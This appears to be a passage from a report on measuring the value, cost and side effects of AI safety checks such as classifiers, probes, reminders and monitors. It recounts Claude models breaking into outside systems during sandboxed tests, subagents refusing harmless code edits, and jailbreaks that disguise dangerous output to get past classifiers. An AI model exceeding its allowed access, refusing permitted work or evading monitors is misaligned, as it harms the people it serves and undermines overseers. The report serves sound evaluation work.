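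Buser and colleagues also argue that projections cannot replace covert tests. Projections only test how well someone reads an X-ray image, whereas a covert test includes hand searches and the rest of the checkpoint. In the equivalent test of an AI product, a tester uses an ordinary account and attempts something harmful from start to finish.

### Measuring marginal catches

A seeded test can show that a check works, but not whether it is needed. To count marginal catches, meaning harmful examples that the rest of the system would miss, an evaluator runs the whole system on the same harmful examples with and without the check. Removing an in-context safeguard means deleting its text, a kind of ablation. Model outputs vary, so each example needs several runs in both conditions.

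Suppose a test with 1,000 harmful examples gives these invented results:

| | The check catches it | The check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Other safeguards stop it | 880 | 70 |
| Other safeguards let it through | 20 | 30 |

The check catches 900 of the 1,000 examples, but only 20 are marginal catches, meaning that the other safeguards missed them. If the check's misses were unrelated to theirs, it would have caught about 45 of the 50 examples they missed. It caught fewer because examples that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for another. Multiplying the miss rates of several checks therefore makes a system look safer than it is.

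A check can have few marginal catches whether its catch rate is high or low. When Anthropic showed 1,053 dangerous commands to human reviewers and to automatic mode, the humans blocked 143, and automatic mode allowed only 6 of those.

Replaying real incidents is an alternative that takes less work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off for those tests. The company replayed records of three incidents to see which checks would have caught them.

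| Model in the incident | Cybersecurity classifiers | Automatic mode's classifier | Monitors that read the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Internal research model | Caught | Mostly missed | Caught |

With the cybersecurity classifiers running, neither automatic mode nor the reasoning monitors would have added any catches. Without the classifiers, each would have caught one incident that the other missed, although the reasoning monitors work after the fact and could only have alerted staff. A check's number of marginal catches therefore depends on which other safeguards are running, and evaluators need to measure it again whenever one of them changes.

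Three incidents are far too few to calculate rates from. Replaying them shows which steps a check would have blocked, but cannot establish that the harm would have been avoided, because the agent might have tried something else after being blocked and the recording only shows what it did without the block.

If a silent check catches examples sent to it directly but catches nothing that the other safeguards miss, another safeguard is probably stopping the harm first. The check may still be worth having as a backup. An evaluator can estimate its value in that role by switching off the other safeguards one at a time in a test environment and counting what the check then catches.

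### Auditing the traffic that the check let through

Seeded tests measure how well a check finds harm that someone invented. To find out whether it misses harm in real traffic, people have to look at items it did not flag. Reading a random sample of these is impractical when harm is rare. According to *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare failures of AI systems, measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million trials. The relative error is typically about 1 ÷ √(np), where n is the number of items and p is the rate, so an error of 10% requires about 100 harmful items in the sample.

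A better method is to sample more heavily where harm is more likely, then weight each item by 1 divided by its chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling. In a small example, *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. Reviewers deliberately read more of the ambiguous reports and found one pregnancy that the model had missed, which counted as about five after weighting.

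Suppose a runtime safety check has let through a million items, and a separate model has given each one a risk score. Reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 items with the highest scores and 1,000 of the remaining 990,000. They find five harmful items in the high-scoring group and none in the other. Because they read one in ten of the high-scoring items, each harmful item they found represents ten, so the estimate is 50 missed harms. A plain random sample of 2,000 items would probably have contained none of those 50.

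If a sample of 1,000 items from the 990,000 in the low-scoring group contains nothing harmful, the rule of three implies that the group could still contain nearly 3,000 harmful items. Sampling high-scoring items more heavily helps only to the extent that the risk scores are right. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) therefore combines the two ideas by dividing items into groups, reviewing some from every group, and favouring the most likely errors within each. It is also better to take the scores from a model other than the check, because the check will give low scores to the harms it doesn't recognise.

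Even a well-designed audit may find too few violations. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), reviewers read both flagged and unflagged transcripts of AI agents, aiming for 25 of each from every benchmark. They struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught were very uncertain.

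An audit can also miss incidents by leaving out the transcripts that contain them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins like those described above and found three incidents. It had left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. It then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. This search found all four incidents again and no others as severe.

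Checking whether the search finds the known incidents is a sensible test, but finding all four shows only, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than about 53% of incidents. Even that bound is optimistic, because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. The large number of transcripts does little to reduce this uncertainty, and testing the search on a few hundred planted incidents would have reduced it more.

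### Testing for deterrence

Deterrence is the hardest explanation to test because someone who decides not to try leaves no record. A seeded test cannot detect it, since the tester makes the attempt regardless. An audit finds no harm whether the check deterred people or nobody was ever interested. Quietly switching the check off doesn't help either, because people may still believe it is running. Announcing the change could invite the harm.

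Deterrence also requires someone who would otherwise try what the check blocks. It is a plausible reason for finding nothing when a classifier blocks requests for malware and users can lose their accounts for making them. It is much less plausible for automatic mode's classifier, which Anthropic tuned mainly to catch an agent making honest mistakes or taking too much initiative.

A staggered rollout could provide some evidence of whether the check deters attempts. The company introduces the check to randomly chosen groups of users on different dates and tells each group when its check starts. Throughout, it counts attempts in every group with the same separate detector, which runs in shadow mode, recording what it finds without acting. If attempts fall in each group shortly after that group learns of the check, and stay level in the groups still waiting, deterrence is a good explanation.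 With a single launch date, the company could not distinguish the check's effect from that of a news story or a new model in the same week.

Real rollouts are often staggered, but seldom at random. Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on some individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, but left it optional for enterprise customers. In October it announced the same default for most of its other apps. Enterprise customers differ from individuals in many ways, and users could choose another setting. An evaluator would have to compare how much each group changed, and assume that the groups would have followed the same trend without the new default.

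Another obstacle is that only the largest products have enough users for such a comparison. Suppose one in 10,000 users tries something harmful each month and the check halves that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a simple comparison needs about 47 expected attempts in the group without the check, which means about 470,000 users in each group for a month.

Attempts could also fall because people have moved to another company's model or learned to word their requests to evade the detector. Conversely, users who don't have the check yet may hear about it and behave as if they did, which would hide a real effect.

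## Counting tokens, computing cost and delay

A coding agent sends its whole context to the model again on every call, so the model may process one short reminder dozens of times. The number of tokens an in-context safeguard inserts is therefore a poor guide to its cost.

### The arithmetic of a repeated reminder

Suppose a program adds a reminder of r tokens to each of N files that an agent reads, and the model makes one call after each read. The first call includes one reminder, the second includes two, and the last includes N. The number of reminder tokens that the model processes is

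r(1 + 2 + … + N) = rN(N + 1) ÷ 2

If the program adds a 70-token reminder to each of 80 file reads, it inserts 5,600 tokens and the model processes 226,800. Doubling the reads to 160 roughly quadruples the number of tokens processed, to 901,600.

Most of these tokens are cheap because of prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier work on the start of a request. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists text read from the cache at a tenth of the normal input price for most Claude models. In the example, 5,600 tokens are new and 221,200 are rereads, so the customer pays the equivalent of 5,600 + 22,120 = 27,720 full-price tokens. Storing new text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, which raises the total to 29,120.

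The discount is larger on some recent models. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list from August 31, shows the same input price for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1's cache price is a quarter of Fable 5's. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the next version reduced both prices. The last column below gives the input cost of the 80 reminders, assuming that new text goes into the five-minute cache at 1.25 times the input price.

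| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cache reads, per million tokens | Cost of the 80 reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1.00 | 29 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | 13 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | 10 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | 7 cents |

The cost of this reminder fell by about two thirds between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 without any change to its text, so an estimate needs a date and a model name. These costs are also based on the prices customers pay. A company that runs its own models needs to know how much computing the reminder uses, which prices indicate only roughly.

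The formula leaves out calls that don't follow a file read. If the agent makes another 100 calls to edit files and run tests after its last read, each one includes all 80 reminders. That adds 560,000 cached tokens and more than doubles the cost on Fable 5.2, to about 21 cents. The total is lower if the agent opens several files in one step or the program trims old material from the context.

Whether ten cents is a lot depends on what the rest of the session costs. The model rereads each reminder as often as the file next to it, so the reminder's share of their combined cost depends only on their lengths. A 70-token reminder makes up 2.7% of that cost next to a 2,500-token file and 26% next to a 200-token file.

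### Checks that break the cache

The position of a check's text in the context can also make the check expensive. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's cache matches the start of each request exactly against recent requests, so a change anywhere in the matching part means recomputing everything after it. A reminder added at the end of the context leaves the cache intact, but a change near the beginning means recomputing most of the context.

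Suppose a conversation on Fable 5.2 has reached 100,000 tokens. Rereading it from the cache costs 2 cents. If a safeguard changes one word at the beginning, the next call has to process and store the whole conversation again, which costs about $1.00, nearly ten times as much as the 80 reminders.

A safeguard could make the model process earlier text again by adding instructions to the system prompt halfway through a conversation, or by including the current time there. Deleting old reminders to save tokens can have the same effect. Each deletion near the start saves 70 tokens on later calls, but the model has to process everything after it again.

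Approval prompts can be costly in the same way, even though they add almost no text. If a prompt goes unanswered for ten minutes, a five-minute cache will expire before the next call. In the example, that call then costs $1.00 instead of 2 cents, and the bill doesn't link the extra 98 cents to the prompt.

### Output tokens and the need for logs

The calculation so far covers only reading the reminder. If the model also reasons about the reminder, or remarks that a file is not malware, it produces output tokens, which cost five times as much as input tokens on all four models in the table. On Fable 5.2, about 31 output tokens per file read, or roughly 23 words, would double the 10-cent cost of the reminders. At 200 tokens per read, the output would cost 64 cents. Output also takes time, because the model generates it one token after another.

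Token estimates can be far off. Piebald put the malware reminder at 87 tokens, while the user who reported the refusals put it at about 400. The quoted text has about 50 words, or about 67 tokens by Anthropic's rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may divide the same text into up to 35% more tokens, which would be up to about 90 here, so Piebald's count is plausible.

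Over 80 file reads, the model would process about 280,000 tokens if Piebald's count is right and about 1.3 million if the user's is. The user may have included other inserted text or some of the model's reasoning, so 400 could be a fair estimate of more than just the reminder. Counting words can't show whether the user did this.

The reminder's text is easy to measure. Anthropic offers a service that counts the tokens in a request before it is sent, so an evaluator can count the same request with and without the reminder and subtract. Each response also includes a usage record that separates new input, text written to the cache, text read from the cache, and output.

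Measuring the extra output is harder, because output length can vary a lot between runs of the same task, even with identical instructions. Suppose the standard deviation of output length between runs is 40% of the average. An evaluator then needs about 250 runs with the reminder and 250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. Detecting a 2% increase takes about 6,300 of each. Searching the output for remarks about malware and counting their tokens takes much less work, but it misses any reasoning that the reminder prompted but that doesn't mention malware.

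### How two-stage checking made classifiers cheaper

A classifier has to read the traffic itself, so its cost depends mainly on its size and the share of traffic that reaches it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, show how much a company can save by changing both. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

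Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, in which one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant.

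Attackers could still get past this design by having the model disguise its output, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the output together with the input. This "exchange classifier" was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the researchers' version of the older system.

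They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, creating a two-stage check like the one in Claude Code's automatic mode. If screening one exchange costs c₁ in the first stage and c₂ in the second, and the first stage passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂

The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed about 10% of the traffic to it. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the large classifier on everything. The new system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, which made the large classifier about three times cheaper. Screening with the small classifier contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

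The formula also shows that the small classifier offers the most room for further savings. It accounted for about 77% of the system's cost because it read everything, so even cutting the second stage's cost to zero would have saved less than a quarter of the total.

The researchers therefore replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which needs no separate model. As a language model generates text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. It smooths its scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the researchers estimate about 377,000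 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision uses a weighted average of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Including the probe's score improves the decision because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do. In a month of production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

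With a nearly free first stage and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the formula gives an average cost of about 0.055, or roughly an eighth of 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving. They compare four systems:

| System | Computing used by the classifiers (last generation = 100) | Production requests refused | Severe weaknesses found per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
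| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The savings in computing did not visibly weaken the protection, but the severe weaknesses behind the last column are too few to show that the system with the lowest computing cost is also the hardest to break. Testers found only one in that system in about 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If the two were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new system would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

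The percentages in these publications have different baselines. The 23.7% compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the first classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the computing used by the last generation of classifiers, and excludes the guarded model. A company that had spent $1 million on the old classifiers would spend about $35,000 on the new ones. Anthropic's "40x" saving is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of any system in the table. The saving over the last generation is about 29-fold.

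The 1% figure may not apply to another company's product, because the same classifier adds proportionally more computation to a small model than to a large one. The probe also requires the guarded model's activations, which a business that uses a model through an API normally can't access.

Refusal rates need the same care. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first figure is the uncertain estimate from 5,000 conversations, and the second comes from running the new system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The drop is about a third if measured from the 0.073% that the 2026 paper gives for the last generation. The new system also refused more requests than the two-stage check it replaced, 0.050% against 0.036%. If those two rates are comparable, the eightfold saving in computing came with 140 more refusals per million requests, which a report on computing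 costs alone would leave out.

### Checks that make people wait

How much delay a check adds depends on whether anything has to wait for it. If an agent cannot act until the check finishes, the user waits for the whole check. If the check runs alongside other work, it adds only the time it keeps running after that work is done. A monitor that reads finished transcripts adds no delay, but it cannot prevent anything that happened in them. As a compromise, the exchange classifier reads the answer in batches while the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

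An agent's actions are harder to check in this way, since stopping a file deletion halfway does little good. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small model that judges each action before the agent carries it out. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the check averaged 600 milliseconds per call. With 4.22 calls per task, it added about 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total task time.

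Timing individual calls misses the delay from any extra calls an agent makes. ShieldAgent-THU, another guard in the same test, took about 1.5 times as long per call as StepGuard but more than twice as long per task (5.25 seconds), because the agent also made more guarded calls, 5.86 instead of 4.22. A check can change what an agent does next, for example by making it retry a blocked action, and every retry brings another check.

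Checks can be much faster. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Uber runs on requests to its customer service agents and other assistants, and on their responses. The median model call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, depending on the load. StepGuard writes about 196 tokens per call, whereas Uber's model writes one, either allow or block. About 93% of the input to Uber's model is a fixed set of instructions, so the system can cache most of its work. The two results come from different hardware and tasks, but the number of tokens written probably accounts for much of the difference in speed.

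Uber's figures exclude the network and the rest of the application. In an earlier comparison of candidate models, the same model had a median of 95 milliseconds, so the result depends on how the company runs and times the model. The fastest candidate took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set.

A median also leaves out the slow cases. In Uber's tests, 90% of calls finished within about 57 to 61 milliseconds and 99% within 77 to 104, so the slowest 1% took at least four times as long as the median. Slow cases matter more for agents because one task can involve many checks. If slow calls are independent, an agent that makes 50 checked calls has about a 40% chance that at least one will be in the slowest 1%. Few people would notice a 100-millisecond delay, but a check that occasionally takes 20 seconds would interrupt a lot of work.

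Two-stage checks make this problem easy to miss. If a second stage delays the answer in the 5.5% of exchanges that reach it, neither the median nor the 90th percentile will include any of that delay. The same people may also wait each time. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a scientist's requests might regularly reach the second stage while most users' requests never do.

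Latency figures can also leave out whole requests. Uber's service rejects 2.1% of production traffic before its model reads it, because the prompts exceed a length limit. The tests used a similar limit, so they contain no long prompts. The rejected group is about twice as large as the slowest 1% that the 99th percentile is meant to describe.

A user's earlier requests can delay later ones. OpenAI runs additional checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests to its GPT-5.6 models, and tells users that these checks can take extra time. If its automated systems find many potentially risky requests in an account's recent activity, the checks may temporarily apply to every request the account makes to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including requests about other subjects. This period has no fixed end date because new risky activity extends it. The user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less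 capable model without these checks.

OpenAI does not say how long the checks take or how many accounts they affect, but an example shows why averages would be misleading. Suppose one account in 200 has every request checked, each check adds 20 seconds, and all accounts send the same number of requests. The average delay across all requests is 0.1 seconds, and both the median and the 99th percentile are zero. Yet someone in the affected group who sends 60 requests a day waits an extra 20 minutes each day. An evaluator has to measure delay by account to find such a group.

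Delay adds little to the bill. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour for the running time of a Managed Agents session, so StepGuard's 2.5 seconds would cost less than a hundredth of a cent. Anthropic doesn't charge for the time a session spends waiting for someone to confirm an action, so a permission prompt that wastes half an hour adds nothing to this charge. The delay affects whoever is waiting, and it may hardly matter if the agent is working overnight and nobody needs the result until morning.

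### What to log for each check

For every interaction, Uber records the check's decision, the agent, the version of the policy, the delay and the outcome. It keeps raw prompts out of its routine measurements and limits how long it stores any text it retains for debugging, a sensible precaution since logs of safety checks can contain sensitive conversations. To work out the costs in this section, an evaluator needs a somewhat longer record:

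- The date, the versions of the check and of the guarded model, and whether the check was active, in shadow mode or off.
- What triggered the check, what it decided, and any score it gave.
- Items that the check rejected without reading, and calls that failed or timed out.
- The number of tokens the check inserted, their position in the context, and how many later calls included them.
- New input, cache writes, cache reads and output for every model call, including calls where the check did nothing visible.
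- Whether the check changed earlier text or paused the work for long enough that the cache expired.
- For a classifier, the computing that each stage used and the share of traffic that reached the second stage.
- When the check started and finished, and separately how long the user or the agent had to wait for it.
- The number of checks and the total waiting time for each task, with the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles and the longest wait.
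- Codes that identify the task, session and account without naming the user, so that an evaluator can see whether the same people bear most of the cost.

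## Measuring the effect on the quality of work

A reminder inserted into a model's context can make unrelated work worse even if the model never refuses anything. The model's code may have more bugs, or its replies may be more suspicious than is warranted. Neither problem appears in a log of flags or on a bill, so an evaluator has to compare work done with and without the reminder.

### How inserted text can affect unrelated work

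Safety text could make a model's work worse in at least four ways: the model could read the text too literally, or the text could conflict with the task, draw the model's attention away from the task, or change the model's tone.

The subagents that refused to edit harmless code read the malware reminder too literally, though they were following one of its possible meanings.

The evidence on conflicting instructions is weaker. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that staff who read transcripts of the company's own Claude Code sessions found contradictory instructions within single requests, such as one to leave appropriate documentation and another not to add comments. Claude generally worked out what the user wanted, but had to think more carefully. Anthropic does not quantify the extra thinking or say how often the result was worse,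 and its example concerns style rather than safety.

Experiments suggest that safety text can distract a model, but they rarely isolate distraction as the cause. For example, *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) inserted short safety phrases into models' reasoning. Scores fell by 2.2 points (about 11 problems) on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and by 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The phrases may have distracted the models, but they could also have made them more cautious or cut their reasoning short.

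For changes in tone, nearly all the evidence consists of user complaints.

### Anthropic's test of the malware reminder

Anthropic tested the file-reading malware reminder about five months before the refusals reported on GitHub. According to its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic gave four models 49 malicious prompts and 61 permitted ones, some of which covered sensitive subjects such as network scanning. It ran each prompt ten times without safety text and ten times with both the reminder and extra instructions in the system prompt.

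| Model | Malicious requests refused, without → with the text | Permitted requests completed, without → with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% → 97.4% | 93.1% → 96.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% → 96.7% | 84.9% → 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1% → 95.1% | 96.6% → 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.2% → 84.3% | 94.4% → 98.5% |

The safety text made all four models much better at refusing malicious requests and also led them to complete slightly more of the permitted ones. On these figures alone, the text seems to have had no downside.

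But the test measured whether Claude was willing to help with sensitive requests, not the quality of its code or how the text affected long sessions. The GitHub report concerned subagents working on a real project. Anthropic also tested the two texts together, so the results don't isolate the reminder's effect. The system prompt's extra instructions may have produced most of the benefit.

The small rise in completed requests is also less certain than the number of runs suggests. For Opus 4.5, the rise is 21 of 610 runs, but the 610 runs came from only 61 prompts. Two or three prompts that changed from mostly refused to mostly completed could account for all of it.

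Comparing different models does not isolate the reminder's effect either. *Claude Code*, an online summary of a later Anthropic system card, lists a 97.5% completion rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the reminder and 93.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 without it. The gap could come from the reminder or from any other difference between the two models.

### An instruction that passed weeks of tests

The best-documented case of inserted text harming a coding agent involves a length limit, not a safety check. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added the limit to Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (its requests to run commands or read and edit files) and to keep final responses within 100 words unless the task required more detail.

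According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company tested this instruction internally for multiple weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. After users complained about quality, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

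It is unclear how reliable the 3% figure is, because Anthropic does not name the evaluation, state its size, or specify whether the drop was three percentage points. It also does not say how many other evaluations it ran. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations on a change that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The drop is more credible because both models showed it on the same evaluation. Withdrawing the instruction was sensible in any case, since its purpose was only to shorten the output.

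The case is relevant to safety text because two short sentences of general instruction lowered a coding score, and weeks of testing on a narrower set of evaluations did not detect the drop. But the 3% is not an estimate of how much a safety reminder would lower quality, because a length limit can do harm in a way that most safety text can't. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems, so limiting what it writes may limit how well it works through them.

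The cause wasn't clear from user complaints either. Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from March 4 to April 7, and a bug repeatedly discarded some sessions' earlier reasoning from March 26 to April 10. These changes affected different groups of users at different times, so Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Comparing results before and after April 16 would not have isolated the effect of the length limit, because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 the same day.

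Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that could make the model less capable.

### Removing most of the system prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. The company had written strong rules to prevent worst cases, such as deleted files, and accepted that some rules would be wrong for some requests. It replaced one rule, to write no code comments by default, with an instruction to match the surrounding code. Anthropic says older models needed the stricter rule because they often wrote incorrect comments without it.

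This result suggests that most of the deleted text no longer improved coding. It doesn't show that the text was harmful, because Anthropic doesn't report that scores rose after the removal. Some lines may also have helped while others hurt, with little net effect. So a long prompt isn't necessarily harmful, and the two short sentences added in April may have done more damage than pages of other instructions.

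"No measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the evaluations could detect, which Anthropic does not specify. The April instruction had passed its first tests too. Coding evaluations are a poor test of a rule against deleting files, because they may contain few situations in which a model would delete the wrong files. Before removing such a rule, an evaluator needs a test that deliberately includes situations where the harm the rule is supposed to prevent could occur.

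### Self-reminders on six small models

In-context safeguards can affect models very differently. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences against jailbreaks on six open models, measuring safety, refusals of harmless requests, accuracy and computing cost. One defence, Self-Reminder, adds an instruction about safe behaviour to the system prompt, which increased the average input by only 35 to 51 tokens, depending on the model.

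The table gives results without and with Self-Reminder. The safe requests contain words that make them sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy for only three of the models. They could not test Self-Reminder on the sixth model, Gemma 2, because it does not support system prompts.

| Model | Unsafe requests accepted | Safe requests fully refused | Grade-school maths, accuracy | Harder maths, accuracy |
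|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 3.0% | 4.8% → 11.7% | 81% → 48% | 48% → 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% → 27.8% | 0.4% → 0.8% | 55% → 54% | 26% → 19% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% → 18.5% | 8.0% → 2.4% | 80% → 75% | 56% → 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% → 21.0% | 6.8% → 9.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% → 33.5% | 0.8% → 3.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

Self-Reminder clearly improved safety only on Llama. DeepSeek, Phi and Qwen accepted more unsafe requests with it, but the percentages imply about 200 prompts, so each increase was only four to seven prompts and could easily be chance. On Llama, the number accepted fell from 15 to 6, which is harder to attribute to chance.

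The reminder also harmed Llama's work the most. Llama refused more than twice as many safe requests and solved far fewer maths problems. An obedient model may benefit more from a reminder and also be harmed more by it, although results from a few models cannot establish that pattern.

Blocked answers or faults in the scoring, rather than worse reasoning, probably explain some of the drops in accuracy in the study. With Self-Reminder, Llama's accuracy on law questions fell from 31% to 9%, about what guessing would achieve on questions with ten options. But it also fell to 9% with LlamaGuard, a defence that inspects answers after the model has written them, so it can block an answer but can't make the model worse at law. An evaluator would have to read the transcripts to find out how many of the drops were caused by blocking or scoring faults.

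Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering it, was the most effective defence overall. Five of the six models accepted at most 2% of unsafe requests with it, and DeepSeek accepted 8.5%. But the models fully refused between 17% and 81% of the safe requests, compared with at most 8% without a defence. Grade-school maths accuracy fell from 55% to 1% on Mistral but did not change on Llama.

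All six models are small and date from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues warn that frontier models may have different tradeoffs. The sizes of these effects are therefore a poor guide to current large models, but the variation between models is more likely to persist. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, also found that explicit safety reminders reduced unsafe behaviour for most models, but unevenly across models and kinds of risk.

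### Setting up the comparison

The basic test is an ablation, which runs the same tasks with and without the safety text and changes nothing else. *Mind the GAP* (2026) does this cleanly by giving every condition the same system prompt, which sets out the model's role, tools and context, and varying only a suffix. One suffix tells the model to verify that each action is authorised, another encourages it to use tools freely, and the neutral condition has no suffix.

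To learn why a reminder causes harm, an evaluator can add two more conditions. One replaces the reminder with irrelevant text of the same length in the same place. If scores fall equally with both texts, the extra text is probably distracting the model. If they fall only with the reminder, its content is the more likely cause. The other rewords the reminder to remove an ambiguity, for example by changing "the code" to "the malware" in the malware reminder. If the refusals then stop, the original wording caused them.

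The test should place the reminder where it appears in the product, with the same triggers and surrounding instructions. Anthropic found that the April length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it in an otherwise empty prompt might have revealed nothing. If two lines give the same instruction, removing either one may also change little because the other remains. After removing lines one at a time, the evaluator should remove related lines together.

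The tasks should include long sessions. A short coding task might trigger a file-reading reminder twice, but a session with 80 file reads triggers it 80 times. To see whether the harm grows with repetition, the evaluator can group tasks by how many files the agent reads in the runs without the reminder. Counts from the runs with the reminder would be misleading, since the reminder may change how many files the agent reads.

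Some sessions should also use subagents and pause for a while. A subagent may run on a different model and know less about why the user wants the work done, so it may interpret a reminder differently from the main agent. Pauses can reveal faults that continuous sessions do not. The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning in March took effect only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and code reviews, automated tests and internal use all missed it.

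Each model that will receive the text needs its own comparison, including any cheaper model that runs subagents. Pooling results across models could hide a large drop in quality on one of them.

For coding tasks, the main measure can be whether the finished program passes tests that the agent has not seen. Refusals, unfinished work and wrong answers need separate counts because they have different remedies. Passing tests doesn't guarantee good code, so reviewers who do not know which version had the reminder should also compare a sample for readability and unnecessary changes. The evaluator should choose the main measure and the smallest drop that matters before seeing the results. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily single out a score that fell by chance or dismiss one that revealed a real problem.

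### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks without a reminder, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop at the usual 5% significance level. If each condition uses a different set of tasks, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the success rate and d is the drop. This gives 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03², or about 2,800 tasks per condition. A fuller formula that allows for the lower success rate in the second group gives about 2,900.

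Running the same tasks in both conditions is more efficient because easy and hard tasks then affect both equally. Only the tasks whose outcome changes provide evidence of a difference. If c is the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction, the number needed is roughly

n = 8c ÷ d²

If 9% of tasks change outcome, the test needs about 800 tasks. If the success rate drops by three percentage points, about 48 of the 800 would succeed only without the reminder and 24 only with it.

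| Drop to detect | Different tasks, per condition | Same tasks, 9% change outcome | Same tasks, 20% change outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 | 290 | 640 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 1 point | 26,000 | 7,200 | 16,000 |

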